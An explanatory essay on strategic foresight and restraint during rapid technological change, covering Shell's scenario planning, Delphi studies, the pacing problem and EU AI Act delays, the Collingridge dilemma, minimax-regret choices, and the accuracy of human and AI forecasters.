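# Strategic foresight and restraint in the use of power during rapid technological change

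## What do strategic foresight and restraint mean, and why does speed matter?

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. Restraint is choosing to do less with a technology than one could, whether in building, releasing or exploiting it. The two become linked when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions around it. Whoever controls the technology must then act on a judgement about where it is heading, because no rule settles the matter and most of the evidence about harms and benefits has yet to appear. The United States government was in this position with nuclear weapons in 1945, as a handful of companies and states are today with artificial intelligence (AI).

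### Foresight, forecasts and plans

Foresight usually starts with horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change, and then moves on to scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict the future. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) illustrates the simplest way to make a set of them. Its example combines two uncertainties, whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to one another, to produce four scenarios. Civil servants then ask how a policy would fare in each.

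Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues at the foresight unit of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy) wrote three scenarios for 2035. In one, the world has split into clusters of states with incompatible digital systems. In another, most human contact takes place in virtual reality. They wrote the scenarios to explore how the OECD could be useful in such a world, and did not claim that either would happen.

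A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, so that someone can later score it. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, trace the divide between scenario planners and forecasters to a disagreement about what anyone can know. Scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge more than whether each is plausible, while forecasters think they can estimate probabilities. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, point out that scenarios don't show which future is more likely, and that forecasts get their precision by answering very narrow questions.

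In ordinary planning, officials mostly estimate what a policy will do if current trends continue, so the plan fails when a trend reverses or something happens that nobody allowed for. The OECD's *Futures & Foresight* guide similarly criticizes forecasts for projecting the future in a straight line. That criticism applies only to simple trend projections, since a forecaster can also put a 20% chance on a sudden break. However, a forecaster can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask.

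Suppose a parliament is writing rules for AI. A plan sets a start date for the rules and works back from it. A forecast might give a 60% chance that they start late. A scenario describes a year in which the technical standards aren't ready and companies rush products to market before the deadline, so that the regulator can consider what it would wish it had done earlier. The European Union faced a similar situation in 2026.

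### What counts as restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, describes restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The broader definition above also takes in temporary delay and the case of an actor that already has the technology and declines to press its advantage. That gives four forms:

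- Not developing. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.
- Delaying. Medical researchers ran no challenge trial of a covid vaccine, in which they deliberately infect volunteers, until several vaccines had won approval by slower methods.
- Not releasing. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version until November.
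- Not exploiting an advantage already held. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union with them.

Much apparent restraint is inability, ignorance or obedience to law. An actor that cannot build something gives up nothing by not building it. Neither does an actor that never saw a use for it. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which arrived in 1733, and Maas attributes the delay to nobody having noticed the opportunity. When an actor obeys a law, the lawmaker has made the choice. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them, so we cannot tell from their compliance what they would have done if free to choose.

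For states, the distinction between restraint and external constraint is less clear. A government that signs an arms treaty limits itself, but because no police force can make it comply, its compliance remains partly a choice, whereas a drug company has to obey its medicines regulator.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, includes only cases in which the actor had substantial value to gain and held back out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on itself. Restraint in the broader sense also includes self-interested caution, such as fear of retaliation.

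Even on the broader definition, it is hard to tell who was tempted. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by means such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Nobody has deployed it, but the benefits would spread over the whole world, and it is not clear that any one government or company could capture enough of them to be much tempted. The essay gives this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

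Maas worries about the opposite mistake, that observers undercount restraint because the weapons states built are better known than the ones they decided against. States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but few people know this. When a state gives up a technology over its risks, people later tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. Maas concedes that states gave up some of the technologies in the Verfassungsblog survey because of cost or doubtful feasibility. A count of abandoned technologies therefore proves little about restraint, and historians have to argue for each motive from the record.

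Restraint also requires the power to change, by one's own decision, whether or when a technology arrives. States and dominant companies have this power, and scientific communities can have it when they control a technique. AI Impacts suggests that scientists' influence is greatest while the technique is new, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the scientific view, and because a field may be small enough for one eminent person to sway it. For example, climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

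### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions governing it. Much of the phrase's popularity comes from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a volume of essays by lawyers, engineers and ethicists. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant argues that technologies are speeding up while legislatures deadlock, regulators take longer to write rules and courts remain slow. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others under none. The problem can arise even without exotic technology. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied pollution deadlines to a particular ozone standard and required the environmental regulator to update that standard periodically, but the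 statute made no provision for what would happen when it did.

If a capability doubles every D months, and a law takes L months to go from the event that prompts it to the day it applies, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. With a doubling time of nine months and a law that takes three years, the capability doubles four times, so by the time the law applies, the capability is 16 times larger than when legislators studied it. If the law then stands unamended for another three years, the factor is 256.

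| Capability doubles every | Law takes 18 months | Law takes 3 years | Law takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 18 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

Halving the time it takes to legislate has the same effect as doubling the technology's doubling time. Either change cuts the technology's growth during the legislative process from 16-fold to 4-fold. This is the arithmetical case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development, but not stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up.

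A doubling time of nine months is realistic for at least one quantity, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in October 2026 that it had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown roughly 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI adds that the rate in 2023 was closer to sixfold a year. Three years at that rate would have multiplied the computing power sold each quarter by 216.

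Three years is also a realistic estimate for a law. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. At a nine-month doubling, the first postponement of 16 months alone adds a factor of about 3.4.

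The delay also changes companies' incentives. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date stays outside the Act unless its maker significantly changes the design, though this exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system launched in time could escape it indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, saw this as an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, since they carry the most obligations.

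The calculation leaves out a lot, and the largest omission is harm. Epoch AI's figure counts chips, which are an input to frontier models (the AI models among the most capable in existence at a given time). But "sixteen times as capable" has no agreed meaning, and harm does not necessarily increase with capability. For example, hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants does harm in proportion to the number of employers who use it, however many chips its maker owns.

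Harm can also grow faster than the arithmetic suggests. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies rose with the quantity in use, so someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. This concern is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. For such a danger, whether the technology becomes that powerful before the law applies matters far more than how much it has grown by then.

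Some laws become outdated faster than others. The AI Act's bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, in force since February 2025, prohibit practices regardless of how capable the system is, so they remain as apt after a sixteenfold increase in computing power as they were before. Marchant recommends rules based on principles for much the same reason, along with expiry dates and mandatory periodic reviews. The factor of 16 measures how outdated the drafters' facts have become, which matters more when a law relies heavily on those facts.

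### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster legislation would not remove a deeper difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but its effects are unknown. By the time they are known, control "has become costly and slow" (Collingridge 1980, quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

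Many effects of a technology become known late because they appear only once large numbers of people use it and arrange their lives around it. This reliance also makes the technology harder to control. Firms invest in it, workers train to use it, and makers of other products come to depend on it, so all of them gain an interest in its survival. Even when a harm is known, control is not guaranteed. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but it stayed on sale for decades.

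Regulators get their chance in the interval between two dates, the one on which they know enough to justify acting and the one on which acting becomes prohibitively expensive. Speed shrinks this interval because it does not move the two dates equally. Take an invented case in which a product becomes entrenched after twelve years and its harm becomes clear after eight. Regulators have four years, just enough for a law that takes three. Of the eight years of learning, three went on waiting for wide use, and five on waiting for an illness to develop and for researchers to trace its cause. Now let the product spread twice as fast. Entrenchment comes after six years. The wait for wide use falls to a year and a half, but the illness still takes as long to develop and researchers as long to explain it, so the harm becomes clear after six and a half years. The interval has vanished. (The five years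 are not far-fetched. Lung cancer in asbestos workers took about twenty to appear.)

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests this dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and rejects its extreme version, that control always fails. New technologies often carry familiar risks, as when a new factory process emits a pollutant that chemists have understood for generations. Control can also catch up late. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as regulators tightened limits. But the article cautions that late control succeeds only if nature can withstand the delay. It also finds that some kinds of risk have been handled less well, including those from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI is closer to these than to coal-fired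 power.

In the book that set out the dilemma, Collingridge also proposed remedies, such as keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. Foresight is meant to bring forward the point at which people know enough to act, and restraint is meant to delay the point at which acting becomes too difficult.

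Restraint can also delay the first day if it stops people from learning. AI Impacts argues that when regulation and public opposition cut the number of nuclear plants under construction from about 1970, engineers also learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but this is partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments.

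## How do governments and companies try to look ahead?

Most of the methods governments and companies use to look ahead were developed between the late 1940s and the 1970s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that began as a US military project. Horizon scanning and expert surveys gather information about what may happen, while technology assessment and role-playing games explore the possible consequences. Scenario planning and robust decision making test a strategy against several possible futures.

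### Early signs and expert opinion

Horizon scanning has no single inventor. Francis Aguilar, a business scholar, described in 1967 how managers pick up news from outside their own firms. In 1975 the strategy theorist Igor Ansoff urged companies to respond to "weak signals", hints too vague to support a forecast. A scanning team first agrees on its subject and on how many years ahead it will look. It then searches research papers, patents, investment news and fringe publications, throws out what decision-makers already know, and groups the rest into themes. Finally it rates each theme by how much it could matter and how soon, and produces a short list of developments to watch. The hard part is choosing which weak signals to drop, since most come to nothing.

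The Delphi method draws on experts' judgement. RAND dates it to the late 1940s, and its best-known early application is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They wanted expert opinion without the drawbacks of a committee, where a persuasive speaker can sway the rest and members dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public. Experts in a Delphi study answer questionnaires anonymously, without meeting. The organisers then send them a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers.

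Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. Of the 150 or so people they approached, 82 answered at least once, and 35 of those worked at RAND. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing 49 inventions that seemed urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each member estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which that member thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988, which the organisers counted as reasonable agreement.

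The middle half of the panel's predicted dates for chemical control over heredity ran from 1982 to 2033, so the organisers asked again and invited anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. The range shrank from 51 years to 26, and the median moved from 1993 to 2000. The median for personality-controlling drugs moved much further, from 2050 to 2000, but the organisers suspected that panel members had read the original question in different ways. They could only conjecture that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, because the panel's membership had also changed.

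This convergence is hard to interpret. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something, or because holding out takes effort, especially when the procedure asks only outliers for their reasons. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they accepted that the method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. The method gives planners a set of dated opinions and a measure of how far the experts disagree.

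### Consequences and reactions

In technology assessment, analysts start with one technology and work out whom it would affect. The congressman Emilio Daddario promoted the idea in the 1960s, and in 1972 the US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment. Assessors describe the technology and how people might adopt it, identify who would gain and who would lose, trace the indirect effects, and compare what lawmakers could do. The Office set out options for Congress and left the choice to its members. In 1987 Denmark's Board of Technology added the consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes the conclusions itself. The Collingridge dilemma is a serious problem for early assessments, because assessors have to guess how people will use something that hardly anyone has used yet.

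In a role-playing game, participants act as the governments, companies or other parties whose decisions will shape the outcome. A referee describes a situation, each team chooses its move, the referee announces the consequences, and the next round begins. Afterwards the players explain what they were trying to do. The Prussian army trained officers with war games from the 1820s, and RAND analysts ran political versions in the 1950s. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes Olaf Helmer's 1967 argument for such games, that an intelligent opponent compels even a narrow specialist to consider things that would not normally influence his opinion. Games therefore suit problems in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, such as a race between AI developers. But one game follows only one path, different players might have taken another, and players who risk nothing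 real may be bolder than the officials they portray.

### Scenario planning at Shell

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to *The man who saw the future* in strategy+business, Leo Rosten, a film-world acquaintance of Kahn's, suggested calling them scenarios. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his methods to companies. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice in France. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to their futures, while the French concentrated on what should happen. Shell's planners did neither and cared most that a scenario was plausible.

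In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised system that planned its operations six years ahead and assumed the future would bring more of the same. Oil projects take longer than six years, so the company also commissioned studies of the year 2000. One predicted that a market that had long favoured buyers would come to favour sellers. Meanwhile Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French subsidiary who had met Kahn, tried scenarios on a local problem. He combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four futures. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, judged the exercise a failure because it yielded only obvious strategies that contradicted one another. The two-by-two grid in the British government's guide also combines two uncertainties to get four futures.

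Wack moved to London in 1971 and worked with Ted Newland, who had started Shell's long-term studies. Their first company-wide scenarios also left the directors asking what they were supposed to do. The directors routinely risked $5 million or $50 million on an exploratory well, so Wack did not think uncertainty itself was the problem. When they drilled, geological theory and comparable sites guided their judgement, but the scenarios offered nothing equivalent.

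Wack's remedy was to separate what was already determined from what was still uncertain. He called an event a "predetermined element" if it had already happened, or almost certainly would, but its consequences had yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, we know that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later.

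The team looked for events that had already happened but whose effects were still to come. American oil production had peaked, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year, so the industrial countries would need far more imports. Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East, so the planners asked what each government there would want. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But the Saudis could not usefully spend that much income, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. Iran could spend the money, but the planners expected its reserves to start shrinking after about five years, which would give it a reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. A disruption was coming, but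 its date, the size of the price rise and the importing countries' reaction remained uncertain.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three assumed a disruption around 1975, when the companies and the oil-exporting countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement. These three differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed that enough energy would somehow be available, and Wack included them largely to show how much one had to believe for that to be true. One of them needed three miracles. Exploration would have to succeed in every oil province at once, although Shell's own staff put the chance in each at only 30%. (Even if only three provinces had to succeed, and their results were independent, the chance would be under 3%.) The exporters would have to deplete their reserves to suit their customers. And there could be no war, accident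 or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would be left.

The directors extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger national companies, and decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. For 1973 the team tailored its message more closely to each audience. It told exploration managers they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told refiners and marketers that theirs would become a low-growth industry, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for investing too much. It also prepared two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

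In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab exporters imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Wack reports that Shell, already decentralised, let its national companies make even more of their own decisions, which helped them adjust. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *Case study*, describe a more concrete preparation. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refineries, saw that petrol had no easy substitute, whereas customers could replace heavy fuel oil with coal or gas. He proposed investing in cracking, a process that turns heavy products into light ones. The investment was very expensive but became highly profitable once prices rose.

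The Shell case has been very influential. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. It is less clear how much the scenarios helped Shell. Choufoer already had his idea, and the scenarios gave him an argument for it. Wack himself says that the scenarios left some managers unconvinced until the events of October. A study at Shell's rival BP also predicted that the exporting countries would restrict supply, and Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, adds that other oil companies were warning governments too. Strategy+business credits the scenarios with helping Shell rise from a weak financial position to become one of the industry's two leaders, but Exxon, the other leader, reached that position without Wack.

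The scenarios were also less accurate than is often claimed. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, went back to the original documents for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The highest oil price in the January 1973 book was $6.15 a barrel, but the actual price was about $13 by 1975. Strategy+business reports that the planners warned of as much as $10. They may have said so in person, but the written record is better evidence. Wack's article also places "the rapids", the team's famous image for the turbulence ahead, among the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson traces the term to a book from October 1974, a year after the embargo.

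There were also losses. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later recalled that the team's work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973 and sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably. Any assessment that credits the scenarios with the refineries should also count the reactor investment against them.

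Historians disagree about how much scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook, in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the method from American nuclear defence projects to corporate planning, and Turnbull reports Fosbrook's doubt that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers, finds that the scenarios had some influence on the company and were also a tool of persuasion. Shell's planners urged governments to save energy partly to weaken the threat of nationalisation. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, similarly argues that Shell used scenarios to answer the claim, made by exporting countries and environmentalists, that oil was a limited resource. Nobody can say how much of Shell's success came from its scenarios, because there is no similar company that had the same information but no scenarios to compare it with.

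Shell's later experience suggests some of what makes scenarios useful. When its planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually offered two. After top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, the planners began interviewing executives at length to find out what worried them. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, conclude that the method became established only after Shell trained people in it and redesigned its planning system.

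### Choosing without probabilities

After writing a set of scenarios, planners still have to decide what to do. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, point out that no single strategy can be best in every scenario, so planners need a rule for choosing one, such as betting on the most likely future or preserving flexibility.

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a strategy when nobody trusts the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts list the available actions, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and connect them in a computer model. They run each strategy through thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which the most promising one fails. Then they amend it, often by adding a step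 to take if a warning sign appears, and run it again. They end up with a strategy that does tolerably well in most futures and a description of those in which it doesn't. The method can't test a strategy against a danger that the analysts left out of the model.

One common way to compare strategies is by regret, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same future. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a person who lacks probabilities for the possible futures should pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a company has a new technology that may turn out to be harmless or harmful. It can deploy it now, release it in stages, or wait. The payoffs below are invented.

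| Choice | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if harmful | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged release | 7 | −4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the technology is harmless, the best choice is to deploy now, so a company that waited has lost 10 − 2 = 8. If it is harmful, the best choice is to wait, and a company that deployed has lost 20. The staged release is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is never off by more than 4, so it wins without anyone having to say how likely harm is. Other payoffs give other answers:

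| Change to the payoffs | Largest regret: deploy now | Largest regret: staged release | Largest regret: wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release yields −12 if harmful | 20 | 12 | 8 | Wait |
| Waiting yields 7 if harmless | 20 | 4 | 3 | Wait |
| Deploying yields 30 if harmless | 20 | 23 | 28 | Deploy now |
| Harm is mild: −2 for deploying, −1 for a staged release | 2 | 3 | 8 | Deploy now |

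The first change matters most for technologies that are easy to copy. A staged release limits the damage only if the company can stop after the first stage, and the company can't recall software that others have copied.

The regret rule ignores any probabilities that people have. On the original payoffs, someone who maximises the average payoff would deploy now if the chance of harm is below about 16%, wait if it is above about 56%, and release in stages in between. A company with good evidence that the chance is 5% would ignore that evidence if it followed the regret rule.

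The rule also has a stranger defect. Adding an option that the company would reject can change its choice between the others, so a regret table is only as good as its list of options. For example, a fourth option might be a crash programme of defences that yields 6 if the technology is harmful and −10 if it is harmless. The company won't choose it, because its largest regret is 20. But it raises the best available result in the harmful future from 0 to 6, which raises the largest regret of the staged release from 4 to 10. The largest regret of waiting stays at 8, so the company now chooses to wait.

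### Joining foresight to the power to change course

The payoffs in such a table also depend on who fills them in, because a company and the people living near its factory may value the same outcome differently. Anticipatory governance tries to include both views in the decision. David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed the approach in the 2000s, mainly through work on nanotechnology. It combines foresight with public deliberation and places social scientists in laboratories so that researchers can reconsider their choices while the work is still easy to change.

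Responsible innovation applies much the same idea to the people who do and fund research. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking systematically about possible effects, and inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the discussion. Reflexivity means that innovators question their own assumptions and purposes. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course as a result, and the other three have little practical effect without it.

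British research councils tried to look ahead with a geoengineering project that planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up, to test equipment for cooling the planet. In 2011 an independent panel asked the scientists for more work on the wider implications and on public engagement, and the councils postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a conflict of interest over a patent application. The water would have been harmless, but the panel also considered what the equipment was for, which an ordinary safety review would not have done.

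Governments have taken up these ideas most readily as funders. Britain's engineering research council adopted a version around 2014, asking researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act, and the European Commission wrote responsible innovation into its main research programme. The OECD's *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance*, a recent primer, addresses policy more broadly and advises governments to build values into the governance of new technologies, improve their foresight, engage society and adapt regulation.

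The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has published ten visions of how AI could affect society, wants governments to place technical experts throughout their institutions, write policies that officials can revise quickly, and pair scenarios with quantified projections. The Centre foresees rapid transformation across its scenarios, whatever AI capabilities they assume. Wack would have been wary of that. He always included a surprise-free scenario, even though it rarely came true, because managers tended to reject a whole set of scenarios if none matched their own expectations.

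Very fast progress would strain responsible innovation. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) tests the approach against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies guard their breakthroughs and governments race for advantage. OpenAI's AI tools o1 and Deep Research drafted the assessment, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. Anticipation does well in the test, since *AI 2027* is the kind of exercise that responsible innovation calls for, but the other dimensions do badly. Public deliberation needs time and open information, but in the scenario capabilities jump within months and the details are secret. Competition also puts a developer that changes course alone at a disadvantage.

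The assessment concludes that responsible innovation is still needed but is not enough. It considers adding licences for the largest training runs, mechanisms that shut a model down when it exceeds set limits, and an international agency to inspect developers. Much of this conclusion follows from the choice of scenario. The scenario assumes that progress is too fast for any slow method to work, so methods that rely on slow consultation are bound to fail in it, and the assessment gives no probability that it will occur. Some of the remedies would also be too slow. Governments would probably need longer to negotiate an international inspectorate than to hold a public consultation, so they would have to create it before progress became that fast.

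## How accurate is foresight, and does anyone act on it?

Researchers can score a forecast once its date has passed, so they know a good deal about how accurate forecasters are up to about a year ahead. Scenarios make no predictions to score, so researchers have instead studied whether companies that practise foresight prosper and whether scenarios change experts' minds.

### Foresight and company profits

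Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in late 2008 and looked up their financial results seven years later. They invited 467 firms, got usable answers from 83, and found profit figures for 70 of these and stock-market values for 42. They used the answers to judge how much foresight each firm practised and how much it needed, given how complex and volatile its market was. About 36% of the firms practised as much as they needed, and Rohrbeck and Kum call these "vigilant". Another 48% practised too little, and 16% practised more than they needed.

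By 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of companies in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth. Their average profitability was 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%. Their stock-market value had grown by 75%, compared with 25% for the whole sample. Firms with more foresight than they needed did worst on the stock market, losing 6% of their value.

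Rohrbeck and Kum found that the most profitable firms in 2008 were less prepared than the least profitable, which counts against the objection that companies have foresight departments because they are successful enough to afford them. But a good manager who takes over a struggling company may introduce foresight along with other improvements, any of which could raise profits. Firms that do unusually badly in one year also tend to move back towards the average, and 2008 was a year of financial crisis. This could partly explain why 40% of vigilant firms rose in their industry's profit ranking, compared with only 9% of the others.

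The sample is also small. The top and bottom groups had roughly fifteen firms each, so the gap between 63% and 24% amounts to about six companies. Rohrbeck and Kum ran no statistical tests, counted any difference above 15 percentage points as significant, and did not control for research spending or ownership. Their result is encouraging, but a company can't use it to estimate how much it would gain by setting up a foresight unit.

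### Scenarios and expert judgment

For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran scenario workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. Shipping executives, government planners and other experts judged real options for investing in roads, railways and ports over the next thirty years. In the first two workshops, the experts answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after studying one, and after discussing them all.

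Earlier experiments on students had given conflicting results about whether scenarios make people more or less confident. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change in confidence. At the port, average confidence was 81% both before and after, although about 70% of the individual judgments had changed. At the federal agency, the share of answers favouring the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group, so some of these changes might have come from talking to other experts or from answering the same question twice.

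More worryingly, experts' general advice shifted to suit the single scenario each was assigned. The organisers assigned scenarios at random within each type of expert, so an expert's scenario carried no information about which future was likelier. When experts changed their judgment of an investment, the new judgment was more favourable 63% of the time if the investment looked useful in their scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it looked wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgments about half as often as the rest. A vivid account of one future can apparently persuade experienced people without giving them any evidence, which is a good reason to show them several. It won't be clear for decades whether the new judgments were better.

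### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass this year scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

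Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as answering 50%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. About 15% of the events they thought impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they thought certain did not. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy declined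 towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. The project trained some of them in probability, put some in teams, and gave more weight to people with good records when it combined their answers. It beat the rival university teams. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites a finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not explain. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.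 Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its results are not evidence of skill at forecasting a decade ahead.

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people over such periods. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

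On ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the model GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Always giving the right answer a 72% chance would earn roughly the first score, and always giving it 68% would earn roughly the second. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But some of the test's questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot could therefore do well on those questions by copying the market.

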